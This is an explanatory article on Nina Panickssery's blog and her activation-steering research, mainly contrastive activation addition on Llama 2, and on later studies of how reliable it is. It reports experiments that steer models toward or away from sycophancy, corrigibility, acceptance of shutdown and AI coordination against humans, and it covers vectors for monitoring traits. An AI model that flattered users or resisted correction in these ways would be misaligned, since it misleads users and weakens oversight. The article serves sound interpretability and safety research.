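# Nina Panickssery's blog: activation steering, machine learning research and views on AI risk

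## What is the blog, and who writes it?

Nina Panickssery is a machine learning researcher at Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models. She writes on a personal site, in a Substack newsletter and on the forum LessWrong, mostly about AI research and AI risk but also about books, ethics, parenting and Soviet music. Researchers know her mainly for contrastive activation addition, a way to change a language model's behavior by adding a vector (a list of numbers) to its internal state while it runs. Her 2023 posts record the experiments that led to this method. Her 2025 posts are mostly essays, several of them about whether advanced AI is likely to destroy humanity and whether anyone should want it to replace humanity.

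### Career and names

Panickssery studied biomedical engineering at Imperial College London and worked as a software engineer at the payments company Stripe before she turned to machine learning, according to the *Research* page of her personal site. She made the change through MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety research with experienced mentors. She took part in summer 2023 in the group of Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher who later co-wrote the paper on contrastive activation addition with her.

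Panickssery is a member of technical staff at Anthropic, where she works on data for pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training, according to MATS in *Nina Panickssery*. She also collaborates with safety researchers through MATS, a similar mentoring scheme called SPAR, and Anthropic's fellowship for outside researchers. Her papers cover steering, attacks on models' safeguards, and the filtering of pretraining data.

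Panickssery published her earlier work as Nina Rimsky. The steering paper first circulated under that name, and other researchers often cite it as "Rimsky et al.", though her own list has it under Panickssery. On GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong, the old Rimsky address opens Panickssery's profile, which links to her current site.

### Where she publishes

Panickssery's personal site has her research page, and her Substack newsletter, at the same domain, has most of her essays. She describes the newsletter as "Writing about whatever currently interests me", and every issue is free. LessWrong is a discussion forum about reasoning and AI, with long comment threads under most posts. Its sister site, the AI Alignment Forum, publishes technical work on making AI systems do what people intend, and the same post often appears on both. Panickssery's LessWrong profile says the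 views there are "purely my own unless clearly stated otherwise", so her posts are not Anthropic's position.

The outlets share many posts, sometimes under different titles. In spring 2025 Panickssery posted several Substack essays on LessWrong as "quick takes", short posts collected on a single page, and marked one as copied from Substack. Her essay against letting AI replace humanity is titled "I don't want aligned AI to replace humanity" on Substack and "Why I am not a successionist" on LessWrong.

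The LessWrong copies have the advantage that people argue with her in the comments and she answers. In October 2025 she wrote on LessWrong that an author's most useful criticism usually comes from opponents, because readers who reject a conclusion from the start tend to check the reasoning carefully, while readers who already agree overlook its flaws. She thought this was less of a problem on LessWrong than elsewhere.

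### What she has written, and when

Panickssery's 2023 posts are research notes, with code and graphs, about steering language models and how neural networks learn. Personal writing came later. Her Substack archive has a June 2024 recommendation of Soviet detective series, a January 2025 list of programming tools, and then ten posts between 16 April and 16 June 2025. Some of these ten are about AI. In one, she argues that a language model's success in programming contests does not yet threaten software engineers' jobs. Others are about alcohol, strict parenting or her favourite songs.

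Even her essays on everyday subjects tend to argue from stated premises. In one from May 2025, she defends unsolicited advice. She argues that giving it is risky, since the recipient may take offence or think the giver stupid, so a person who gives it anyway shows that they consider the recipient important or rational enough to be worth the risk. Keeping quiet, in her view, is mostly self-protection. When the discussion under the post turned to people who hold back because they fear someone's power or care a lot about that person's opinion, she conceded that there was "a real tension" between that kind of respect and the kind she had described.

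In another essay from the same month, she discusses the idea that AI makes general knowledge obsolete. She compares two men in a forest, one attentive to raw sounds and smells, the other an expert on plants and birds. The expert notices more because he knows more, and looking things up afterwards would not give him the same experience.

Panickssery's LessWrong posts from the summer of 2025 include a short story and a defence of negative utilitarianism (the ethical view that reducing suffering matters more than adding happiness) as more intuitive than people think. Another post covers breastfeeding and IQ, where the apparent effect shrinks as researchers control for more confounding factors. By September she had also reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, and asked what people mean when they predict that an AI will become a "utility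 maximiser", an agent that always favours the outcome scoring highest on one consistent scale of preference.

She also comments on the industry she works in. In October 2025, in a thread on whether AI was writing 90% of Anthropic's code, she pointed out that people produce far more throwaway scripts and plots because language models make them so easy to create. AI's share of the code can therefore be much larger than its share of the value. She proposed measuring instead how much longer the next Claude model would take to ship if the staff did not use the current one for coding.

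The newsletter directory Reletter lists 48 issues of the blog in its entry *Nina Panickssery*. Those from late 2025 include notes on *Talent*, a book by Tyler Cowen and Daniel Gross about spotting able people, and an essay on Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about choosing between boxes whose contents a predictor has already fixed. The newest, "Reasons to post", dates from about December 2025 and gives four reasons for publishing one's opinions online. No later post has turned up, but this is weak evidence that Panickssery has stopped writing, because directories can lag behind the newsletters they index and she has left gaps of months before.

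### How a language model works

In her technical posts, she assumes some familiarity with how language models work internally. A language model is a neural network, a very long calculation with adjustable numbers, often billions of them, called weights. Training the model means adjusting its weights until the calculation gives useful results.

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones, and gives each token a vector, typically thousands of numbers long. The vectors then pass through a series of layers, the successive stages of the calculation. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, every token has one running vector, the residual stream, that each layer reads from and adds to. A layer that receives the vector x and computes f passes x + f to the next layer. Because f also depends on earlier tokens, the vector for "bank"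 can encode that the text is about a river. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every token that could come next. It picks one, appends it to the text and starts again.

An activation is the list of numbers that the network computes at one layer for one piece of text. The weights stay fixed once training ends, but the network computes new activations for each text. Training changes a model's behaviour by changing its weights, while activation steering changes the activations as the model runs and leaves the weights as they are.

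In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. A number called the loss measures how wrong its predictions are, and after each batch of text an algorithm adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the loss. A model at this stage continues text plausibly, but it may well follow a question with more questions, as some documents do.

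Fine-tuning is further training that adjusts the pretrained weights towards behaviour the developers have chosen. In one common form, training from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the language model learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. People sometimes prefer agreement to accuracy, so this training can encourage sycophancy, a model's tendency to say what the user seems to want to hear.

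### The 2023 notes on how networks generalise

Panickssery had two projects at MATS. One was on activation steering. In the other, she and Dmitry Vaintrob, a participant in the same group, studied what a network learns when more than one rule would fit its training data. For example, a model that scores well for honesty might have learned to report what its training suggests is true, or to agree with whoever is asking. The two rules can give the same answers in training but different answers later. The pair feared that steering and human feedback might correct the model's behavior on familiar examples without changing the underlying rule.

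In *Decomposing independent generalizations in neural networks*, Vaintrob and Panickssery (2023) built a small task that a network could solve with either of two rules known in advance. They blended each image of a handwritten digit, pixel by pixel, with a random pattern that stood for the same digit, so a network could name the digit from either the handwriting or the pattern. A network trained only on the blends learned both rules, although either would have been enough. It reached about 95% accuracy on the blends and still scored above 50% on pure digits and on pure patterns, where guessing would give about 10%.

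To separate the two, they used the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how steeply the loss rises as the weights move in each direction. The steepest directions, its top eigenvectors, are the ones that matter most to a task. Suppose the aim is to keep the digits and remove the patterns. The method takes a steep direction v for the patterns, strips out whatever part of it also matters to the digits, and shifts the weights along the remainder:

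Δθ = t × (I − VᵀV)v

Here Δθ is the change in the weights, t sets its size, I is the identity matrix, and V contains the steepest directions for the digits. The shift damaged the network's performance on patterns but largely preserved it on digits. The same method could also damage performance on digits while largely preserving it on patterns. Vaintrob and Panickssery concluded that the network contained two largely independent mechanisms.

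The pair gave the network in these tests extra training on pure digits and pure patterns to get a cleaner signal, which probably made the mechanisms easier to tell apart. They reported that a network without this training behaved similarly on a quick look. They also isolated one mechanism in a still simpler network without being told what to look for, but did not expect this version of the method to carry over well to large models. Large models are also a problem because the compute needed to find the Hessian's eigenvalues grows roughly with the square of the number of weights, while the compute needed for training grows roughly in proportion to that number. They called the results a proof of concept.

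A network learning two rules when one would be enough is hard to reconcile with the common belief that training favours the simplest solution. *The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape*, a related note from August 2023, explains that simple solutions may occupy larger regions in the space of possible weights, but the training algorithm follows the local slope, which need not lead to them.

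In October 2023 the pair tried a different tool at a hackathon in Melbourne. They wanted to know whether a single number, the learning coefficient, could distinguish a network that has learned a rule from one that has memorised its examples. The learning coefficient measures roughly how many weights have to be right for the network to do its task well. Formally, randomly chosen weights have some chance of bringing the loss within a given margin of the best possible, and the coefficient describes how quickly that chance shrinks as the margin narrows. The task was modular addition, which is addition on a clock face with p hours. On a clock with 7 hours, 5 + 4 makes 2.

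Panickssery and Vaintrob (2023) found in *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition* that, for networks that had learned the rule, the estimated coefficient grew linearly with p, at about 8p. They also trained networks on tables of random answers, which can only be memorised. For these networks, the estimate grew roughly with the square of p, and for p up to 25 it nearly matched the number of table entries the network had to store, apart from a constant offset. The estimates for networks that had learned the rule were about twice the theoretical minimum of 4p, and Panickssery and Vaintrob suggested that these networks might be using at least two copies of the mechanism at once. They had expected to be off by a factor of ten or more, and the result made them more confident that such measurements could work on much larger networks.

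The evidence is weakest for networks still in training. Panickssery and Vaintrob reported that the estimate reflected the change from memorising to generalising even though it used only the training data. One reader commented on *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition* that they could not find that change in the graph. The reader wrote that the coefficient did begin to climb faster, but that the falling training loss alone could explain this.

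## How does contrastive activation addition work, and what did it show?

Contrastive activation addition (CAA) uses a vector computed by comparing a model's activations on many pairs of texts. In each pair, one text shows a behaviour and the other shows its opposite. Panickssery developed the method in the summer of 2023 from a simpler technique that used only one pair.

### The precursor: a single pair of prompts

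The simpler technique came from Alex Turner, a safety researcher who later co-wrote the CAA paper, and his colleagues. They described it in May 2023 in "Steering GPT-2-XL by adding an activation vector". GPT-2-XL is a 2019 OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights. The team ran it on the word "Love" and then on "Hate", recorded the residual stream at an early layer both times, and subtracted one recording from the other. They multiplied the resulting vector by five and added it near the start of a new prompt, "I hate you because". GPT-2-XL normally continued this prompt with an insult. With the vector added, it continued "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

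Earlier researchers had found steering vectors through training. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) computed them using only subtraction in *Activation Addition*, the paper that grew out of the post. But the technique was unreliable. The team picked the best of three completions for their examples, adding "Love" without subtracting "Hate" did not make the text more loving, and after an hour of trying they had not found a vector that made the model speak French. A vector from a single pair also contains a lot of noise, since "Love" and "Hate" differ in more than sentiment and the vector includes every difference.

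### Panickssery's experiments in July 2023

Panickssery first checked whether the idea worked in other models. In *Activation adding experiments with FLAN-T5*, she used a Google model with an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output. She fine-tuned one small version to list the ingredients of a dish and another to describe how someone would feel in a situation. She recorded the activations for one question and added them inside the encoder while the model worked on a different question. When she mixed "winning a poetry competition" with "breaking a leg" in equal parts, the model described someone in pain and surprised, but also triumphant at overcoming an ordeal. The broken-leg activations had no effect when she added them at a tenth of that strength, and they removed the triumph at ten times that strength.

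A reader asked how Panickssery could tell a real mixture from two unrelated ideas placed side by side. She replied that her judgement was subjective and that a stronger model could score the outputs more rigorously. Mixing at later layers of the encoder seemed to work better, while mixing in the decoder often produced bad grammar.

Most chatbots have no separate encoder, so Panickssery moved to Llama 7B, a Meta model with only a decoder. At Dmitry Vaintrob's suggestion, she added only the attention values, the part of a layer's calculation that carries information between tokens. This produced more intelligible text than adding the layer's whole output. The examples in *Activation adding experiments with llama-7b* are fairly crude. Adding activations from "Baguettes, Cheese, Croissants" made the model name Paris as the capital of Germany. Subtracting activations could reverse an effect. When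 she subtracted those from "I am helpful, harmless and honest", the model described someone who meets friends and has no interest in their jobs, marriages or children. She wanted a reliable way to make vectors for a chosen purpose, such as honesty.

Her next post, *Reducing sycophancy and improving honesty via activation steering*, applied this to sycophancy. She distinguished opinion sycophancy, where a model sides with the user on a question that has no correct answer, from dishonest sycophancy, where it repeats a claim that it internally represents as false. She took 5,000 pairs of texts from an Anthropic dataset in which a person gives their background and views, then asks whether the model agrees with a claim. One text in each pair ended with the sycophantic answer and the other with the opposite answer. She ran the base version of Llama 2 7B on both, took the difference in activations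 at the last token in layer 29 of 32, and averaged it over all the pairs.

Panickssery changed Turner's method by averaging over thousands of pairs, which removed much of the noise, and by adding the vector at every token after the prompt instead of at fixed positions near the beginning. She reasoned that a cleaner vector should work as a general push towards one kind of output, so there was little reason to expect it to work at only one position.

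The vector came from questions of opinion, but it also changed answers to questions of fact. Panickssery tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. The model wrote that a penny dropped from the Empire State Building would kill you when she added the vector, and that you would be fine when she subtracted it. Adding the vector lowered the model's scores and subtracting it raised them, which she took as evidence that sycophancy about opinions and sycophancy about facts share a cause.

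Commenters offered other explanations. One pointed out that TruthfulQA questions often have two obvious answers, the popular one and the literally true one, so even an unrelated vector might push the model from one to the other. A comparison with random vectors would have tested this. Another commenter suspected that the vector only changed how much the model attended to the earlier part of the conversation. Panickssery thought this unlikely, because the vector pointed away from words such as "truth" and "honesty" and towards words such as "agree".

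### Chat models and better contrast pairs

In August she repeated the work on Llama 2 7B Chat, which Meta had fine-tuned with human feedback. In *Modulating sycophancy in an RLHF model via activation steering*, the steered model praised a plan to eat dessert at every meal, and at one layer it called 2 + 2 = 5 "an absolute truth". Panickssery suggested that the model contains something like a single decision point between pleasing the user and describing reality, since a change at one layer was enough to shift it between the two.

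Reducing sycophancy proved harder than increasing it, an important limit because a developer would normally want to reduce it. Subtracting the vector sometimes made the model disagreeable instead of honest, which caused factual errors. When a commenter asked for results that included the unsteered model, Panickssery ran a new test and reported that subtracting the vector had much less impact than adding it. She still thought subtracting it helped truthfulness in some settings.

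A week later, in *Understanding and visualizing sycophancy datasets*, she looked at why some datasets gave better vectors than others. She plotted activations in two dimensions to see whether sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers formed separate clusters. The clusters were clearest in the chat model, from about layers 10 to 15 onwards. Multiple-choice questions with answers A and B worked well because nothing before the letter reveals whether the answer will be sycophantic, so all the relevant information is in one token. The model also tends to justify whichever letter appears in its answer, even one it would not have chosen, so at that token it is about to argue for or against the user's view.

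She also found that the sycophancy vector made the model more likely to pick A over B on neutral questions, so the vector had captured something besides sycophancy.

### The method step by step

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) published the full method in December 2023 in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. Panickssery had the idea of using a dataset of contrast pairs and ran most of the experiments. ACL, a leading language processing conference, published the paper in August 2024 under her earlier name, as Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), and gave it an Outstanding Paper Award.

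The method begins with a set of two-choice questions about one behaviour. For corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, one question asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang. Answer A consents and answer B refuses. The researcher makes two copies of the question, adds the letter A to one and B to the other, and runs the model on both. In each run, the researcher records the residual stream at one chosen layer, at the position of the letter. Subtracting the recording for the refusal from the recording for the consent gives one difference, and the average of these differences over all the questions is the steering vector:

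v = (1/N) × Σ [a(p, c⁺) − a(p, c⁻)]

Here N is the number of contrast pairs, p is a question, c⁺ is the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour, c⁻ is the letter of the other answer, and a is the activation at the chosen layer. To steer the model, the researcher multiplies v by a coefficient k and adds the result to the activation at that layer, at every token after the user's prompt. A positive k makes the behaviour more likely and a negative k makes it less likely.

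Suppose that activations had only two numbers and that the dataset had only two pairs, with differences (2, 1) and (4, −1). The steering vector is their average, (3, 0). The first number is positive in both differences, so it stays positive in the average. The second has opposite signs, perhaps because of the topics of the two questions, so it cancels out. If the model's activation on a new prompt is (5, 2), subtracting the vector gives (2, 2), which moves the activation away from the behaviour without changing its second number.

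Real vectors have thousands of components, and the cancelling is never this neat. Anything that regularly accompanies the behaviour in the dataset stays in the average. For example, if the sycophantic answer were A more often than B, part of the vector would represent the letter A.

### Results on Llama 2 Chat

Panickssery and colleagues tested CAA on the chat versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion and 13 billion weights. They chose seven behaviours, built each vector from 290 to 1,000 pairs, and kept back 50 questions per behaviour for testing. The behaviours were corrigibility, sycophancy, refusal, hallucination (making things up), coordination with other AIs at the expense of humans, myopic reward (preferring a small reward now to a larger one later) and "survival instinct". The last label is misleading, because the scoring instructions and sample answers show that a high score means willingness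 to be shut down.

They tried adding the vectors at every layer, with coefficients of 1 and −1. The effect was largest around layer 13 in the smaller model and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the larger one. They then tested whether vectors made from multiple-choice questions also changed free-form answers. GPT-4 rated these answers from 0 to 10 for how strongly they showed the behaviour.

| Behaviour | Multiple choice, 13B: subtracted / unsteered / added | Free-form, 7B: subtracted / unsteered / added |
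|---|---|---|
| AI coordination | 0.20 / 0.22 / 0.39 | 0.58 / 0.26 / 0.94 |
| Corrigibility | 0.45 / 0.57 / 0.83 | 2.30 / 2.82 / 4.70 |
| Hallucination | 0.42 / 0.54 / 0.78 | 2.60 / 3.28 / 3.84 |
| Myopic reward | 0.44 / 0.49 / 0.66 | 0.20 / 1.65 / 4.38 |
| Survival instinct (acceptance of shutdown) | 0.28 / 0.35 / 0.63 | 4.28 / 4.75 / 5.66 |
| Sycophancy | 0.56 / 0.63 / 0.60 | 0.26 / 0.58 / 1.26 |
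| Refusal | 0.56 / 0.78 / 0.86 | 4.60 / 4.62 / 4.62 |

The multiple-choice figures are the average probability that the model gave to the answer showing the behaviour. Steering moved most of them a long way in the intended direction. Sycophancy, the behaviour Panickssery had studied longest, was an exception, because adding the vector slightly lowered it in the larger model. In the free-form test, the refusal vector did almost nothing, and subtracting the coordination vector slightly raised the score. Larger coefficients had stronger effects but also made the text worse, so the researchers kept them small.

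Other tests examined what the vectors represent. A vector from layer 13 also worked at other layers, but its effect dropped sharply around layer 17, perhaps because the model had already used the relevant information by then. Vectors from the base version of Llama 2 also worked on the chat version, which suggests that fine-tuning left these representations mostly unchanged. The refusal vector could also be used to detect refusal. In an answer declining to hack into someone's Instagram account, the activations for "I cannot help" pointed along the vector, while those for the description of the hacking pointed against it.

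### Comparison with prompting and fine-tuning

The researchers also compared CAA with the simpler method of prompting. They wrote a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message) for each behaviour and another for its opposite. In the 13B model, the vector alone increased the behaviour more than the prompt alone for four of the seven behaviours, and using both gave the highest score for five. Corrigibility rose from 0.57 to 0.79 with the prompt, to 0.83 with the vector and to 0.93 with both. The prompts were short, and Panickssery and colleagues accepted that better ones might have matched the vectors. They argued that CAA is still more reliable because nobody has to search for a good prompt, although CAA does need a dataset, a layer and a coefficient.

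They also fine-tuned the 7B model on the same multiple-choice questions and compared its free-form answers with those of the steered model. Fine-tuning increased the target behaviour more than the vector did for five of the seven behaviours, all except myopic reward and sycophancy. For three behaviours, adding the vector after fine-tuning raised the score further, and subtracting it lowered the score. CAA took under five minutes on one GPU per vector, while fine-tuning took ten minutes on two.

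The sycophancy result is weak evidence on whether steering generalises better than fine-tuning. The model fine-tuned towards sycophancy scored 0.00 for it in free-form answers, which the researchers described as a failure to generalise from multiple choice. But it picked the sycophantic answer on only 44% of the held-out multiple-choice questions, less often than it would by guessing, so it seems not to have learned the behaviour in the first place.

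Alex Turner reported an earlier version of the comparison on LessWrong in January 2024. It is more informative here because its fine-tuned models scored above 95% on held-out multiple-choice questions. Claude 2 judged 8% of the unmodified 7B model's free-form answers sycophantic. Fine-tuning towards sycophancy raised the share to 12.5%, adding the vector raised it to 22%, and doing both raised it to 32.5%. Fine-tuning against sycophancy lowered it to 2%, and subtracting the vector lowered it to 1%.

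Turner explained the larger increase by saying that fine-tuning only raises the probability of the chosen letter, so the model learns nothing more from the data once it picks that letter almost every time. CAA puts each letter in the model's answer in turn and compares the resulting activations, so a difference remains even when the model would never choose one of the letters. A commenter suggested that fine-tuning might match CAA if it gave more weight to answers that the model initially rated as unlikely.

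### Effect on general knowledge

The researchers used MMLU, a test of general knowledge across 57 subjects, to check whether steering made the model worse at other tasks. They gave the 13B model ten questions from each subject, each with two possible answers, so guessing would score 0.50. The unsteered model assigned the correct answer an average probability of 0.63. With the various vectors added or subtracted, the average ranged from 0.57 to 0.65, and they concluded that CAA had no significant effect on performance.

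That reading is generous, because the unsteered model scored only 0.13 above guessing. Subtracting the hallucination vector cut that margin to 0.07, and subtracting the sycophancy vector cut it to 0.08. Most developers would want the method to reduce hallucination and sycophancy, but those two changes lowered the score on this test the most. By comparison, subtracting the sycophancy vector raised the 13B model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, by only 0.02.

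### Criticism on LessWrong

Turner's January post, *Steering Llama 2 with contrastive activation additions*, claimed that CAA outperformed fine-tuning and few-shot prompting (putting a few sample answers in the prompt), but readers questioned both comparisons.

In the prompting test, sycophantic examples raised sycophancy in the 13B model by more than the vector did. Non-sycophantic examples raised it too, which suggested that something was wrong with the prompts. One commenter called the comparison unfair, arguing that an ordinary honest answer does not stand out as "not sycophantic", so a model could hardly learn to avoid sycophancy from a few examples. The commenter thought a plain instruction not to be sycophantic would have been a better test.

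Panickssery agreed that this was "a fair criticism". She had written the examples only to display the behaviour, without optimising them to change it, and said she should rerun the test with better ones. She also pointed out that every experiment had used the same system prompt, "You are a helpful, honest and concise assistant", so the model was already instructed to be honest, which she thought had made the results stranger. In a future replication, she would vary the system prompt for the prompting test and leave it empty otherwise. The final version of the paper uses system prompts written for each behaviour, which addresses much of this problem.

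The argument about fine-tuning began in August 2023, when Turner welcomed Panickssery's results on the chat model as an improvement on Meta's fine-tuning. Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, replied that Meta had probably never trained against obvious sycophancy, and that the problem would go away if it did. When the January figures came out, a commenter said they proved Greenblatt right, since fine-tuning had almost eliminated sycophancy and left the vector nothing to remove. Turner answered that he had predicted the two methods would add to each other, not that steering would outperform fine-tuning. The data could not settle the question because sycophancy was close to zero in both cases, and he offered to repeat the experiment on a harder dataset.

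More broadly, Greenblatt questioned the relevance of the experiments. He accepted that steering could sometimes achieve more than fine-tuning with the same number of examples. But he thought that training on multiple-choice letters and testing on free-form answers was an unnatural way to use fine-tuning, and that people could easily recognise the sycophancy in these datasets and train against it. He was more interested in cases where human supervisors cannot tell that an answer is bad, which none of the experiments tested.

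## Has activation steering held up, and what does she think of it now?

Activation steering has only partly held up. Other researchers have confirmed that CAA vectors shift a model's average behaviour, but on many individual questions a vector does nothing or has the opposite effect. A good prompt usually controls a model better and does less damage. Panickssery has become sceptical. In October 2025 she wrote that papers on steering make her cringe slightly, though she also gave a reason to continue the research.

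### Reliability tests in 2024

The original paper reported averages for each behaviour, which can hide the questions where steering fails. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) examined each question separately in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They made CAA vectors from 40 multiple-choice datasets for Llama 2 7B Chat and for Qwen 1.5, an Alibaba model with 14 billion weights. They ran each question at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and recorded how strongly the model preferred the answer showing the behaviour. "Steerability" is the slope of the line through those points. If the preference rises from −1 at strength −1 to 3 at strength 1, the steerability is 2. A negative slope means the vector pushes the model away from the behaviour.

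Steerability varied widely within every dataset, and in several it was negative for almost half the questions. Questions about myopic reward fell into two clusters, although this behaviour had the largest average increase in the original free-form test.

Part of the variation came from the answer letters, a problem Panickssery had already run into with her sycophancy vector. Tan and colleagues made each letter the target answer equally often, but many vectors still worked better when the target answer had a particular letter, such as B for the corrigibility dataset.

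They also tested whether vectors still worked when the prompt included instructions for or against the behaviour. Datasets that were easy to steer without these instructions were usually easy to steer with them, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen (1 would mean an identical ordering). But vectors tended to transfer less well between prompts if the unsteered model behaved differently under them. This weakness matters because developers most need steering where a model does not already behave as they want.

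In November 2024, Braun, Krasheninnikov and colleagues reviewed this and related work, some of it their own, in *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs*. They complained that researchers mostly tested steering on multiple-choice questions, which make it look more effective than it is, and that each team used its own datasets. They also noted that steering can damage a model's general ability. In one study, it sometimes worsened answers to complex questions as much as halving the pretraining compute would. But vectors that worked in one setting tended to work in others, so a developer could check a vector with little effort before relying on it.

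Joschka Braun, the review's first author, then looked for the cause of the failures. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026), a thesis written in 2025, Braun tested CAA on 36 datasets with Llama 2 7B Chat. Steering was more reliable when the activation differences from the contrast pairs pointed in similar directions, and also when the activations for the two kinds of answer formed well-separated groups along the vector. A developer can measure both properties before steering. Braun concluded that CAA fails when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents a behaviour.

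### Comparison with prompting and fine-tuning

In the first version of the CAA paper, Panickssery and colleagues claimed that the method outperformed fine-tuning and few-shot prompting. The published abstract claims only that CAA has an effect on top of fine-tuning and system prompts. Later benchmarks support the weaker claim.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for working a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into a model's answers to unrelated instructions. It used 500 concepts and Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion weights. A language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 on how well it expressed the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and an answer with a zero on any of them scores 0.

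| Method | What it changes | Average score, 0 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The input text | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Activations, through a trained edit | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (2B model only) | All the weights | 0.676 |
| LoRA | The weights, through a small trained update | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Activations, with a trained vector | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | Activations, with a vector computed from averages | 0.239 |
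| Sparse autoencoder | Activations, along a feature found by a second network | 0.165 |

Difference in means, the method in the table closest to CAA, scored about a quarter as high as prompting. The comparison does not test CAA directly, because the positive and negative examples were not matched pairs and mentioning a bridge is a different task from being less sycophantic.

A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, showed that its low score came partly from poor labels for the features. When they chose features using labelled data and gave each a separate strength, it came close to LoRA but stayed below prompting. They thought the comparison with prompting could seem unfair, since developers train these models to follow prompts. They still described steering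 as "controlled damage", useful for research but less so in production.

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026), a larger comparison, shows the damage clearly. It tested 23 methods on the same two Gemma models and also measured knowledge, mathematics, bias and safety. Every activation steering method that expressed the target concept more strongly than prompting also caused more side effects. This time the training examples were matched pairs, as in CAA. On the smaller model, difference in means raised the concept score by 0.31 and lowered fluency by 0.26, while prompting raised the concept score by 0.96 and lowered fluency by 0.01. A newer method that adjusts the strength of steering at each token raised the concept score by 1.31, but its answers followed the instructions much less closely than prompted answers did.

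Steering one behaviour can also change others. This happened often across the 67 behaviours and three models in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026). The effects were not always symmetrical, since steering A could increase B while steering B reduced A. But they were regular enough to predict, which would let a developer check for the most likely problems first.

### The newest test of CAA itself

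The most direct recent evidence is Raj's *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026), which tested CAA on its original seven behaviours in four models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Raj chose the strongest steering that kept losses on three general tests within a limit of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points, then checked the result on new questions. The study covered 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction.

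With a limit of 1 point, Raj found a usable setting for only 24 combinations, and 9 of these passed the second check on both behaviour and general ability. With a limit of 3 points, 40 of 55 passed. The strict limit may make CAA look worse than it is, because Raj counted a setting as safe only if even a pessimistic estimate of the loss stayed within it. The effects on behaviour averaged 0.124 on a scale from 0 to 1, while random vectors of the same size had almost no effect.

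With settings that passed at 3 points, accuracy still fell by about 10 points on average on school mathematics problems, which Raj had not used to choose the settings. There were only 64 questions, so most of the individual drops were within the margin of error.

In free-form answers, CAA worked best on sycophancy. On a scale from 0 to 4, the average score was 2.29 without steering, 2.77 with the vector added and 1.35 with it subtracted. This is more encouraging for developers who want to reduce sycophancy than Panickssery's 2023 results, where subtraction had the weaker effect. Raj chose the strength separately for each direction, which may account for some of the difference. The hallucination score rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 whether Raj added the vector or subtracted it, although subtraction was meant to lower it. A language model assigned all these scores, and Raj did not check them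 against human ratings.

### Vectors for monitoring

Averaged vectors are better at detecting a concept than at producing it. Wu and colleagues also measured how often each method ranked a text containing a concept above one without it. Difference in means did so about 94% of the time, slightly more often than prompting a model to judge the text.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes Anthropic's persona vectors as a way to get a vector for a character trait from only a written description of it. The calculation is much the same as in CAA. Developers can watch for the trait by measuring activations along the vector, or subtract the vector to suppress a trait that fine-tuning has accidentally introduced.

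### The October 2025 note

In late October 2025 Panickssery wrote on LessWrong that her instinctive reaction to yet another steering paper was to "slightly cringe at the naiveté of the idea". It seemed odd to her to train a model and then adjust its activations or weights by hand. She asked why developers would not train directly for the behaviour they want, with better data or a better reward.

She called steering "un-bitter-lesson-pilled", a reference to computer scientist Richard Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". Sutton argued that AI researchers repeatedly build their own understanding of a problem into their programs, and that these programs eventually lose to general methods that use more computing power to learn or search. In chess, for example, programs that relied on massive search defeated those built around human ideas of good play.

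The benchmarks partly support her instinct. Yang and colleagues found that trained steering methods generally had a better balance of effect and damage than untrained ones. But the bitter lesson fits CAA imperfectly, because the vector comes from data and people choose only the examples, the layer and the strength.

She then argued that steering is worth further work because a model develops a rich set of concepts during training, shaped by far more computation than anyone could put into designing them by hand. A developer may want a change that closely matches one of these concepts but is hard to describe in a prompt or demonstrate with training examples. Changing the model's internal state could then be the cleanest option.

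### Replies to the note

One commenter thought that steering was meant for safety and science, not for making models more capable. Panickssery answered that she was talking about controlling models in production, which includes "be truthful" and "write in X style", not about using steering to test models or theories about them. The commenter replied that training directly for a behaviour does not always produce it, because a model can learn goals its developers did not intend.

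This is a real problem for her first argument, and she and Vaintrob raised a version of it in 2023. But they had the same worry about steering, and even if training fails in some cases, that does not show steering would work in those cases.

A second commenter questioned Panickssery's case for steering, suggesting that features from a sparse autoencoder might be the model's own concepts but that vectors from contrast pairs did not seem to be. She answered "Perhaps", and added that contrast vectors might still come closer to natural features than training on the same prompts would. A single vector has far fewer adjustable numbers than a whole network, so it is less able to fit accidental patterns in the data. She said she should check for new research. She had made a related point in a 2024 comment, saying she expected averaging over more contrast pairs to cancel more of the irrelevant features.

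The research gives her only limited support. The letter biases survived averaging even in balanced datasets. Braun used seven styles of prompt to make vectors for the same behaviours, and these vectors pointed in clearly different directions but worked about equally well. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) compares several ways of learning a sycophancy vector, and the methods that steer at every layer also produced vectors with little similarity to each other. If each vector captured the model's one concept of sycophancy, they should be more alike. Evidently, a vector can change a behaviour without matching any single concept behind it.

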